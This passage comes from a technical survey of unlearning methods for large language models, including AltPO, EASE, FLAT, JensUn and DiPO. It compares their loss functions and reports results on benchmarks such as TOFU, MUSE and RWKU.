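Without the reasoning, the model refused more thoroughly but answered other questions worse, a familiar pattern of over-refusal. Including the reasoning reduces this over-refusal, and this comparison is the strongest evidence for the method. The definition of the scope also matters. When Liao and colleagues widened the scope on TOFU from author profiles to personal information in general, the model began to refuse questions that only hinted at something personal.

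The comparison with other methods is less convincing. NPO scored close to zero for refusing on WMDP biology, but the grades were based on how relevant, explicit and helpful the refusals were, and NPO is not designed to produce such refusals. The same DeepSeek model wrote the training refusals and graded the results. The full method's average grade for the quality of other answers is 4.2, equal to the original model's, but only because a higher grade for readability offsets declines of about a quarter in specificity and a fifth in logic.

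Translating the biology questions into Spanish or Russian lowered the refusal grade by less than half a point, so the model's refusals depend on the subject and not just the wording. The model must therefore retain enough information about hazardous biology to identify questions about it. The supervised part of the loss trains this ability, and any removal of the underlying facts has to come from the gradient-difference term.

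## Would a plausible false answer be a better target than a refusal?

When asked about an author absent from its training data, a retrained model usually replies with a fluent sentence that gets the facts wrong. If the goal is to match that model, a refusal is a poor target because the retrained model would rarely write one. Alternate preference optimization (AltPO), the method of Mekala and colleagues, trains a model to give plausible wrong answers instead.

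### Alternate preference optimization

The original model writes the wrong answers from a prompt that contains the question, the true answer, and an instruction to write another version with different but plausible details. In TOFU, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The model's false answers made the parents a florist and a chef, a dentist and a financial adviser, or an audiologist and a veterinarian.

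Each substitute $y_{\text{alt}}$ then serves as the preferred answer in DPO, with the old answer $y$ as the dispreferred one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_{\text{alt}}) - h_\theta(x,y)\,]\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The expectation runs over the forget set and over several substitutes for each question.

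If both answers begin with "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are", the log-probabilities of those words appear in both of this loss's log-ratios and cancel, so the gradient acts only from the first word where the answers differ. NPO, by contrast, pushes down the probability of the whole sentence, including the author's name. With IDK-DPO, the refusal usually differs from the old answer at the first word, so nothing cancels.

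With only one substitute answer per question, the model could learn a new false fact and give it with high confidence. Mekala and colleagues therefore sample five, and train for two passes instead of ten to keep the number of updates the same. Forget quality on TOFU's 10% task was 0.06 with one substitute, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The average probability that the model gave its own answers fell steadily, from 0.87 with one substitute to 0.65 with ten. Low confidence makes false answers less harmful, but the retrained model was more confident, giving its wrong answers a probability of 0.89.

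The substitutes can also leak the facts they should hide. Two of the five printed substitutes for the author Rajeev Majumdar describe his father as a painter and his mother as an author, and a third alludes to the same professions. This agreement suggests that the model was repeating memorized facts. Generating the substitutes with a base Llama-2 model never trained on TOFU avoids this problem, and those substitutes worked about as well, with a forget quality of 0.71.

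### Good forget quality with nonsensical answers

TOFU's forget quality is computed from the probabilities of prewritten sentences, not from the text the model generates. Mekala and colleagues added two measures that use the generated text. For *forget utility*, GPT-4o mini gives each answer to a forget-set question a 1 if it is coherent and doesn't contradict the question, whether or not it is true. A clear refusal also gets 1, but an answer that alters the author's name gets 0. For *cleanness indistinguishability*, a small classifier estimates the probability that each answer is not gibberish. The score, as with forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which here compares these estimates with those for the retrained model's answers.

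The results for the 10% task with Llama-2-7B are averages over three runs.

| | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility | Cleanness indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 | $10^{-13}$ |
| IDK-DPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | $10^{-26}$ |

NPO scores about as well as AltPO on the two standard TOFU measures. With 400 questions, their p-values of 0.74 and 0.68 correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.048 and 0.051 between the unlearned and retrained models' truth-ratio distributions, and those gaps differ by only one question. Yet only a fifth of NPO's answers made sense. When asked for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the NPO model began its answer with "bHs she San's his el friend". NPO roughly matched the retrained model's probability of true answers relative to false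 ones, but it left the model unable to answer the way the retrained model does.

Gibberish probably accounts for only part of the failures. The classifier gave NPO's answers an average probability of 0.72 of being clean text, so many were likely readable sentences that contradicted the question. The exact failure rate is uncertain because the same paper's ablation table lists NPO's forget utility as 0.52, but even then nearly half of the answers would be useless. IDK-DPO's 0.65 is also worse than it looks, since any coherent refusal would have counted as a success.

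AltPO only partly matches the retrained model. With Llama-3.2-3B, it kept a forget quality of 0.51 and a forget utility of 0.86 but failed the cleanness test, with a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, its privacy score was as low as NPO's. Attacks that look for training data could still distinguish the AltPO model from the retrained one, even though its answers read like ordinary guesses.

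### Positive and negative feedback

Mekala and colleagues took the loss apart to see which half does the work. Every version in the table has a retain loss.

| Training on forget-set questions | Forget quality | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on substitutes | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.87 |
| DPO form, substitutes only | $3 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.95 |
| Supervised training on substitutes, gradient ascent on old answers | 0.14 | 0.49 |
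| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Positive feedback alone gave sensible answers but almost no forgetting by TOFU's test. This is similar to IDK fine-tuning, although a substitute competes with the old fact more directly than a refusal does, because it often puts a different profession in the same place in the sentence. That competition evidently had little effect on the paraphrased answers in the truth ratio. Negative feedback alone, which is NPO, produces forgetting but not sensible answers. Combining substitutes with plain gradient ascent passed the forgetting test but damaged about half of the answers, so AltPO also depends on the DPO loss, whose gradient fades.

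### The cost of teaching falsehoods

AltPO trains a model to say things its developer knows are false. Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out answers in which the model has low confidence, which is one reason they use several substitutes. They leave open whether an unlearned model should refuse or guess.

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that false answers are acceptable after unlearning because the retrained model, and even the original one, may also give them. On this view, the earlier fine-tuning is at fault, and developers should reduce hallucination there or add a separate "I don't know" adjustment to the weights. The argument covers only errors that a retrained model would make anyway, not those that the unlearning data introduce, which can spread well beyond the forget set.

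*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that training models on false answers to unlearn real-world knowledge substantially raised their hallucination rate on unrelated tasks in HaluEval, a general test of hallucination. Relative to how much the models forgot, the increase was larger than for any other kind of method in the comparison. The paper proposes that a model that repeatedly fits false targets learns a general habit of inventing plausible statements.

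Mekala and colleagues point to an earlier sign of the same problem in the paper that introduced the RWKU celebrity benchmark, where a model trained using DPO with invented facts began to hallucinate about people outside the forget set. AltPO includes a retain loss to prevent this, and its model utility on TOFU suggests that the loss largely works for authors and common facts. However, TOFU doesn't test for a wider tendency to fabricate.

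Avoiding false targets doesn't guarantee truthful answers either. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on models that invent software package names, cites a dilemma from earlier work: aggressive unlearning makes the model less useful, while cautious unlearning lets it fill the gap with new fabrications. The proposed remedy is to fall back on a refusal, which brings back the problem of deciding when to refuse.

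### Answers that other data still support

A second objection, which applies even if false answers are acceptable, is that the retain set may support some of the information in the forget set. If a retained article describes one of Carmen Montenegro's novels as historical fiction, a model retrained without the forget set would probably name that genre. Training the unlearned model to answer "Romance" instead would move it away from the retrained model, which is the standard for unlearning.

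*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general criticism of unlearning objectives. A refusal target puts nearly all the probability on a template, a uniform target spreads it evenly over the possible answers, and a suppression target pushes the probability of some set of answers below a chosen level. Each is a substitute for the distribution that matters, the retrained model's $p_R(y \mid x)$, and equals it only in special cases. A uniform target, for instance, is right only when the retrained model would give every answer the same probability.

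Suppose that a method suppresses a set of answers $A$, to which the retrained model would give the probability $\rho = p_R(A \mid x)$. If the unlearned model $\pi$ gives the set at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha < \rho$, then

$$\text{TV}(p_R, \pi) \ge \rho - \alpha, \qquad \text{KL}(p_R \,\|\, \pi) \ge \rho \log\frac{\rho}{\alpha} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\alpha}.$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers. The first inequality follows because $A$ is one such set. For the second, we group the answers by whether they are in $A$. Grouping cannot increase the KL divergence, and the divergence between the two grouped distributions is smallest when $\pi$ assigns $A$ the maximum allowed probability, $\alpha$.

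If the retained article leads the retrained model to answer "historical fiction" with probability 0.4, and unlearning pushes the probability of that answer, $\alpha$, down to 0.01, the total variation distance is at least 0.39 and the KL divergence is at least 1.2 nats. Pushing $\alpha$ down to 0.001 hardly changes the total variation bound but raises the KL bound to 2.1 nats. Gradient ascent and NPO both push $\alpha$ toward zero if nothing opposes them, and the KL bound then grows without limit.

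Refusal training also suppresses every response except the refusal template. If the retrained model would attempt an answer 98% of the time and the unlearned model does so 5% of the time, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.93. The same kind of bound applies to training on plausible false answers, because a model that had memorized five of them would give too little probability to the other guesses the retrained model would make.

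Cong and colleagues conclude that the set $A$ of suppressed answers is hard to choose, because a set that is too narrow leaves paraphrases of the old answer available, and one that is too wide includes answers that the retained data support. This is a strong argument when the aim is to match a retrained model, but a weaker one when the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge.

### Subtracting the forget set's contribution

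Their alternative is to estimate how much the forget set changed the score of each possible answer. If $p_D$ is the original model's distribution, the required correction is

$$\Delta(y,x) = \log p_D(y \mid x) - \log p_R(y \mid x),$$

and subtracting it from $\log p_D$ gives the retrained model's distribution exactly. An error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If the remaining errors are at most 0.1 for every answer, each probability comes within about 22% of its correct value. In practice nobody knows $p_R$, so the size of the errors is unknown as well.

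The method, EASE (Evidence Attribution and Subtraction Estimator), approximates the correction with two small assistants. Each is a shortened copy of the original model with LoRA adapters. A *deletion assistant* learns to predict the forget set together with the retain examples most similar to it. A *compensation assistant* learns to predict only those similar retain examples. Both also learn to give flat predictions on the data they should ignore. When the model generates text, EASE combines the logits $\ell$ of all three models for each next token:

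$$\ell_{\text{EASE}} = \ell_{\text{original}} - \beta^-\,\ell_{\text{deletion}} + \beta^+\,\ell_{\text{compensation}}.$$

Suppose both coefficients are 0.8, a typical setting. If "Historical" has a logit of 20 in the original model, 18 in the deletion assistant and 6 in the compensation assistant, its final logit is 10.4. If "Romance" has a logit of 12 in the original model and 5 in both assistants, its logit stays at 12, and it becomes the more likely word. If retained examples had also trained the compensation assistant to predict "Historical", that word's final logit would have been higher.

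On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, the EASE model's truth-ratio distribution diverged from the retrained model's by 0.016, compared with 0.268 for SimNPO and 0.050 for ULD, an earlier method that subtracts a single assistant model. The confidence intervals for EASE and ULD overlap. On the 10% task, forget quality was 0.65 for EASE, 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.09 for NPO. Tuning may explain part of the gap between EASE and NPO, since Mekala and colleagues obtained 0.68 for NPO on the same task and model.

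A further test gave Llama-3.2-1B, after the 1% task, 232 requests that each asked about one forgotten and one retained author. The scores measure how much the response overlaps with each of the two correct answers.

| | Overlap, retained author | Overlap, forgotten author |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.255 | 0.374 |
| Retrained model | 0.246 | 0.282 |
| NPO | 0.165 | 0.310 |
| SimNPO | 0.251 | 0.365 |
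| EASE | 0.259 | 0.245 |

EASE kept the retained half of the answer and lost more of the forgotten half than the retrained model did. In one published example, the NPO model declined to answer the question about the forgotten author and did not go on to answer the retained question. EASE answered the retained question correctly, but it misspelled the forgotten author's name and credited the author with an invented prize for an invented book. EASE therefore doesn't solve the misinformation problem.

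EASE also does not always avoid the suppression it was meant to replace. On MUSE's news articles, its score for knowledge of the forgotten text was 32.3, almost equal to the retrained model's 31.7. But on the Harry Potter books it scored 6.0, compared with 30.3 for the retrained model, so EASE removed much knowledge that the model could have learned from other data.

EASE is also sensitive to the choice of similar retain examples. On the 5% task, its aggregate score in one set of tests was 0.56 with 40 examples, but 0.23 with 20 and 0.18 with 80. Searching a larger pool for closer matches also ruined the score, which the theory doesn't explain. Running the assistants brings the total computation to about 1.56 times that of the original model alone. The original weights still contain the information meant to be forgotten, so anyone who has them can run the model without the correction.

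### Vague answers and invented reasoning

The same group had earlier tried to avoid falsehoods by making the preferred answer vague. In *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits each old answer into separate facts, finds the smallest set whose removal stops the disclosure, and writes a new answer from the rest. A DPO-style loss then trains the model being unlearned to prefer the new answer to the old one, with extra weight on the sensitive words. For the invented author Elvin Mammadov, whose books deal with LGBTQ+ themes and Azerbaijani culture, the unlearned model wrote of "a broad range of cultural insights".

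On TOFU's 10% task, the method withheld the sensitive facts in 89% of cases and kept 92% of the knowledge in the retain set, while IDK-DPO withheld 85% and kept 70%. Without the preference loss, the method withheld only 70%. When the preferred answer was the old one with its sensitive words blacked out, the model withheld 81% and kept 86%, so writing a complete new sentence helped. The model's answers still had an overlap of 0.52 with the old ones, compared with 0.25 for IDK-DPO, because the method deliberately keeps the non-sensitive facts. It therefore suits a request to hide particular details, but a request to delete everything about a person would require removing those other facts too.

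Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can reveal a fact in those steps even when the final answer omits it. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) have the model generate a false answer and then a chain of reasoning that leads to it. In each round, the current model answers the forget-set questions again, and a SimPO loss trains it to favor the false answer and its reasoning over these new answers. The dispreferred answers therefore reflect what the model still reveals. The model forgot much less when they came from a fixed set of old answers.

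On questions about real public figures, accuracy on the forget set fell from 80% to 32%, while accuracy on the retain set stayed at about 80%. The measure of leakage in the reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44. These reductions are large but fall well short of the complete removal claimed in the paper's abstract. NPO reduced accuracy to 37% on the forget set, but it also reduced accuracy to 23% on the retain set, and the model stopped writing out its reasoning.

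In a version of TOFU for reasoning models, NPO also scored zero on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while CiPO scored between 56% and 61%. This is weak evidence against NPO. The benchmark's published starting model already scored zero before any unlearning, so Li and colleagues trained a replacement that scored 62%. After unlearning, NPO and all the refusal methods scored nearly the same as the discarded model on general knowledge and mathematics, so their shared setup may have been faulty.

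## What changes when the loss is built from a divergence?

IDK-DPO and AltPO train towards different answers but use the same DPO loss. Three other methods instead derive their loss from a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The KL divergence and the total variation distance belong to a large family of divergences called *f-divergences*.

### What an f-divergence measures

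Suppose that one model answers the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre with "historical fiction" 90% of the time and "romance" 10% of the time, while for another model the figures are 30% and 70%. Call the two distributions $P$ and $Q$. The ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$ is 3 for "historical fiction" and 0.14 for "romance", and both ratios would be 1 if the models agreed. An f-divergence applies a convex function $f$, one whose graph never bends downwards, to each ratio. The function must satisfy $f(1) = 0$. The divergence is the average of the results, weighted by the probabilities in $Q$:

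$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right).$$

With $f(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$, the divergence is the total variation distance, which is 0.6 in the example. With $f(t) = t\log t$, it is the KL divergence, which is 0.79.

The sum runs over all possible answers, far too many for a language model. The *variational form* replaces it with averages over samples. A convex curve is the upper edge of all the straight lines that lie below it, so $f(t) = \max_u\,[ut - f^*(u)]$. The *conjugate* $f^*(u)$ is the distance by which a line of slope $u$ through the origin must move down to fit under the curve. Choosing a slope $g(y)$ for each answer gives

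$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sup_g\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[g(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[f^*(g(y))]\Big\}.$$

We can think of $g$ as a score that should be high for answers typical of $P$ and low for answers typical of $Q$. For total variation, $f^*(u) = u$ and scores must lie between −½ and ½. The difference between the average scores under $P$ and $Q$ is largest when "historical fiction" gets ½ and "romance" gets −½. The averages are then 0.4 and −0.2, so the difference is 0.6, as before.

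### The FLAT loss

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, use this form to train a model away from its old answers. (They are a separate group from the one behind weighted gradient ascent.) Their method, FLAT, pairs each forget-set question with a template answer, usually "I don't know". The templates play the role of $P$ and the old answers that of $Q$. The score comes from the model itself. Let $m_e$ be the average probability of the template's tokens and $m_f$ that of the old answer's tokens. The loss for one question is

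$$\ell_{\text{FLAT}} = -g^*(m_e) + f^*\big(g^*(m_f)\big),$$

where $g^*$ is a fixed function that depends on the divergence. For total variation, $g^*(v) = \tfrac12\tanh v$, and for KL, $g^*(v) = v$ and $f^*(u) = e^{u-1}$. The two losses are therefore

$$\ell_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\tanh(m_f) - \tfrac12\tanh(m_e), \qquad \ell_{\text{KL}} = e^{m_f-1} - m_e.$$

The derivatives with respect to $m_e$ and $m_f$ measure how strongly each version learns the template and forgets the old answer. The table also includes the other two divergences Wang and colleagues tried, Jensen–Shannon and Pearson.

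| Divergence | Learning, $m_e = 0$ | Learning, $m_e = 1$ | Forgetting, $m_f = 1$ | Forgetting, $m_f = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Pearson | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

At the start of unlearning, when the template is improbable and the answer is well memorized, total variation puts more than twice as much weight on learning the template as on forgetting the answer. By the end, these proportions have reversed. KL starts with equal weights and ends with about a third as much weight on forgetting as on learning.

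None of these weights changes by more than a factor of three during training. A much larger effect comes from averaging probabilities instead of log-probabilities. The gradient of $m_f$ is

$$\nabla_\theta m_f = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_\theta \log p_k,$$

so FLAT multiplies each token's gradient-ascent gradient by the token's own probability $p_k$. Apart from the factors in the table and the division by length, this is weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 1$. It also explains why the loss has a bound. An average probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so even the KL version stays between −0.63 and 1, although the KL divergence itself can be infinite. The choice of divergence only adjusts a weighting that one could write down without it.

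The same factor applies to the template. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.0001 at the start of its answer, the gradient on that token's logit is about 0.0001 times the answer's other factors, whereas ordinary refusal training gives it nearly the full weight. Training therefore does very little at first to raise the probability of the token that decides whether the model refuses.

The theory offers limited support for the method. In the variational form, the best score for an answer is the slope of $f$ at the ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$, but FLAT uses a fixed formula. Because the templates and old answers are fixed texts, training cannot move the two datasets further apart and can only make the model better at scoring one above the other. Wang and colleagues prove that an estimate of the divergence approaches the true value as the forget set grows, but the proof requires both distributions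 to cover the same answers, and refusals and biographical facts do not overlap in this way. The proof also requires a smooth, strongly convex $f$, which excludes total variation. Even where these conditions hold, the theorem does not establish what happens to the model's other knowledge.

### Does FLAT work without retain data?

FLAT's loss uses neither a retain set nor a reference model, which Wang and colleagues present as its main advantage. In the smaller tests, the model still kept its abilities. They fine-tuned OPT-2.7B on the Harry Potter books and then unlearned passages from them. The KL version of FLAT kept average accuracy on nine general benchmarks at 0.469, close to the original 0.476, and perplexity on Wikipedia text at 15.5, while NPO's perplexity rose to 19.7.

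Forgetting was modest, however. FLAT reduced a combined measure of the gap between the model's text overlap with the books and a retrained model's from 1.53 to 1.32, compared with 1.26 for NPO. FLAT did much better with Llama-2-7B, reducing the gap from about 3.7 to 0.21, compared with 0.52 for NPO. FLAT used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ in these runs, while the baselines used the rates from their original papers, so smaller steps may explain some of the difference in preservation.

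On TOFU's 1% task with Llama-2-7B, the total-variation version had a utility of 0.637, slightly above the original model's 0.635, and a forget quality of 0.054. IDK fine-tuning and IDK-DPO had the same forget quality, while NPO reached only 0.007, but such differences mean little because the task has only 40 questions. The average probability of the old answers remained 0.53 under total variation and 0.76 under KL, compared with 0.18 for the retrained model.

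For the conference version, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran FLAT with total variation on the larger tasks, which are a harder test, with and without an added retain loss.

| | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $3\times10^{-13}$ | 0.63 | $5\times10^{-14}$ | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.0001 | 0.46 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.0001 | 0.48 | 0.042 | 0.41 |
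| IDK-DPO | 0.00005 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| FLAT | 0.022 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| FLAT, retain loss | 0.145 | 0.49 | 0.077 | 0.52 |

Without retain data, FLAT nearly destroyed the model on both tasks and did more damage than NPO. With a retain loss, it was the only method to pass the forget-quality test on both. Wang and colleagues respond that the fictitious authors in TOFU are easy to separate, so retain data help more here than they would in the cases they care about, where a developer usually has only the content to forget. Such cases are a reason to want a method that doesn't need retain data, but they don't show that FLAT is one. In 2026, Pang and colleagues still describe FLAT as requiring neither retain data nor a reference model. The formula requires neither, but the results on these two tasks don't support leaving out retain data.

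The strongest evidence for FLAT comes from MUSE's news articles. Without retain data, the total-variation and Jensen–Shannon versions scored 31.8 and 38.5 on retained knowledge, compared with 55.2 before unlearning, while NPO scored zero. But the KL version also scored zero, and the Pearson version scored 0.2. The paper counts 0.2 as a success because it accepts any score above zero. The weights in the earlier table do not explain this split, since KL ends with the weakest relative push against the old answer. Wang and colleagues call KL the most consistent of the four versions, but this result does not fit that description.

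FLAT also depends on a suitable template. When GPT-4o wrote an evasive answer to each question of the 1% task, the unlearned model still reproduced 94% of the words of the old answers, compared with 52% when the template was "I don't know". GPT-4o tended to repeat words from the question, which made its answers resemble the ones the model was meant to forget. Cong and colleagues extend their objection to refusal targets to FLAT, because somebody has to design its template by hand.

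### The Jensen–Shannon loss of JensUn

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, also train towards a refusal but apply the divergence directly to next-token distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each of two distributions with their average $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Since $M$ is at least half of $P$ everywhere, $P(y)/M(y)$ never exceeds 2, so $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ is at most $\log 2$. The same holds for $Q$, so the JSD is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ has no such limit, because $P(y)/Q(y)$ can be arbitrarily large.

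JensUn builds a target by repeating "No idea" until it is as long as the old answer. At each position, it minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the model's distribution and one that puts all the probability on the target token. For retain data, it minimizes the JSD between the current model's distribution and the original model's, so it needs a reference model only for the retain loss.

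If the target token has probability $q$, the KL loss is $-\log q$ and the Jensen–Shannon loss is

$$\log 2 + \tfrac12\big[q\log q - (1+q)\log(1+q)\big].$$

The gradient on the token's logit is the derivative of the loss with respect to $q$, multiplied by $q(1-q)$. Its size is $1-q$ for KL and $\tfrac12 q(1-q)\log(1+1/q)$ for the JSD.

| Probability of the target token | KL loss | Jensen–Shannon loss | KL gradient | Jensen–Shannon gradient |
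|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.034 |

Singh and colleagues contrast this bound with gradient ascent, whose loss can decrease without limit. Only a lower bound prevents that, and the KL loss towards a fixed target also has one, at zero. The KL gradient on a logit also never exceeds 1. The upper bound of $\log 2$ instead flattens the loss where the target is improbable, so the gradient towards the refusal starts near zero and peaks when $q$ is about a third.

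The early steps matter because the current and original models are identical at the start, so the retain loss has no gradient and cannot offset the large forget gradient under KL. Singh and colleagues measured both gradients during training and found that they stayed close under the JSD. Under KL, the forget gradient was much larger at first, and the quality of the model's answers dropped and did not recover.

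In the forget term, the divergence again acts as a weight, multiplying the gradient of ordinary refusal training by $\tfrac12 q\log(1+1/q)$. In the retain term, it can keep the model from drifting but does little to bring back an answer the model has already lost. If the original model was almost certain of a token and the current model's probability for it falls to 0.0001, the gradient that should restore it is only about 0.0005.

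### JensUn's forgetting and utility

Singh and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and used related questions as retain data. A question counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every rewording of it. For the win rate, an automated judge compares the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means equal quality. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

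| | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 32 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 50.4 | 57.7 | 0.10 |
| KL | 1 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 0.48 |

Comparing JensUn with the KL baseline is the closest test of the divergence itself. The KL baseline forgot almost as much as JensUn but retained less and gave noticeably worse answers, even though every method had a tuned learning rate and retain coefficient. So the choice of weighting measurably helped here. The methods scored nearly the same on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

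JensUn also largely avoided the needless refusals that other refusal training causes. Only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related retain questions were refusals or degenerate text. The retain loss probably helps, since it compares whole distributions and penalizes any rise in the probability of "No" at the start of an answer. Replacing "No idea" with "Don't know that" also gave a forget accuracy of zero.

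Forgetting was less complete on RWKU, the celebrity benchmark, where Phi-3 Mini had to forget ten people at once. Accuracy on direct questions about them fell from 79% to 6% with JensUn and to 50% with NPO. On fill-in-the-blank questions, accuracy with JensUn was 16%. Accuracy on direct retain questions fell substantially, from 61% to 42% with JensUn and to 38% with NPO. With twenty people to forget and the same settings, JensUn left accuracy on direct questions about them at 17%.

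As in IDK fine-tuning, JensUn's forget term never acts on the wording of the old answer, so these results could mean that the model learned to refuse well. Singh and colleagues also report that the model is unusually resistant to relearning, which is more direct evidence on whether JensUn removed the knowledge.

### Distribution preference optimization

A preferred answer can be hard to choose, as the trouble with templates and invented facts shows. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, replace the pair of answers with a pair of next-token distributions that they compute from the model's own logits. At each position of the old answer, they take the most likely tokens, for example the top 5% of the vocabulary, and put their logits $z$ in a vector $m$ that is zero elsewhere. Then

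$$\pi_m = \text{softmax}(z + \alpha m), \qquad \pi_f = \text{softmax}(z - \alpha m).$$

The distribution $\pi_m$ is more confident than the model, and $\pi_f$ is less confident. On forget data, $\pi_f$ is the preferred distribution $\pi_w$ and $\pi_m$ is the dispreferred distribution $\pi_l$. On retain data, the two swap roles.

Suppose "Historical" has a logit of 20 and "Romance" has a logit of 12, and ignore all other words. The model gives "Romance" a probability of 0.0003. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the logits become 10 and 6 in $\pi_f$, which raises the probability of "Romance" to 0.018. In $\pi_m$ they become 30 and 18, and the probability of "Romance" is almost zero. Training therefore makes "Romance" more likely and "Historical" less likely, much as the inverted hinge loss does, and nobody has to write an alternative.

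The construction is partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit changes both $\pi_f$ and $\pi_m$ but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It also treats every position the same way, even where the likely token is an ordinary word. Qin and colleagues consider this safe because the vocabulary contains so many other tokens.

Their loss, DiPO, puts KL divergences into the form of DPO. Let $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi')$ be the KL divergence summed over the positions of the answer. Then

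$$\ell_{\text{DiPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[D(\pi_l\|\pi_\theta) - D(\pi_w\|\pi_\theta) + D(\pi_w\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - D(\pi_l\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big).$$

Minimizing it moves the model towards $\pi_w$ and away from $\pi_l$. Most of the expression cancels, however. In $D(\pi_l\|\pi_\theta) - D(\pi_l\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the terms with $\log \pi_l$ drop out, and the same happens for $\pi_w$. What remains is

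$$\ell_{\text{DiPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\sum_v\big[\pi_w(v) - \pi_l(v)\big]\,h_t(v)\Big),$$

where $h_t(v)$ is the log-ratio of token $v$ at position $t$ between the current and reference models. This is DPO with the log-ratios averaged over two distributions at each position, in place of the log-ratios of two written answers. The new element is the pair of distributions, and the divergences are only a way of deriving the loss. As in DPO, the loss has a floor of zero, and one weight for the whole answer fades as the gap grows.

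On TOFU, averaged over five runs, the method had the best forget quality of the methods that Qin and colleagues ran themselves.

| | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| DPO, retain loss | 0.0001 | 0.02 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.05 |
| DiPO | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

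On the 10% task, p-values of 0.86 and 0.45 correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.043 and 0.061 between the truth-ratio distributions. The two gaps differ by only seven questions in 400. The scores come from the pass with the best forget quality, and Wang and colleagues criticize this way of choosing results. Qin and colleagues report that DiPO stayed near its peak until the end of training, so its score should fall less than most methods' scores if a fixed stopping point is used instead.

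DiPO's forget and retain losses worked well only together. When an ordinary retain loss replaced DiPO's, forget quality on the 10% task fell to $3\times10^{-5}$ and utility rose to 0.65. When NPO was combined with DiPO's retain loss, utility was 0.004, lower than the 0.07 of NPO alone. DiPO's retain loss therefore does not strongly protect utility by itself, and its forget loss is probably mild enough to need little protection. The experiments do not separate the effect of the loss's form from that of its strength, because a different retain coefficient might have made either combination work.

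DiPO also seems to be a mild method on MUSE. It kept the score for retained knowledge at 51.5, close to the original 54.3, while NPO with a retain loss reached 40.5. But verbatim memory of the articles it was meant to forget was still 31.7, above the retrained model's 20.8, and privacy leakage was 98. In one TOFU example that Qin and colleagues mark as successful forgetting, the question is what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The correct answer is English, and the unlearned model wrote that her earlier works were in English and her newest are in Chinese.

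### The losses compared with NPO

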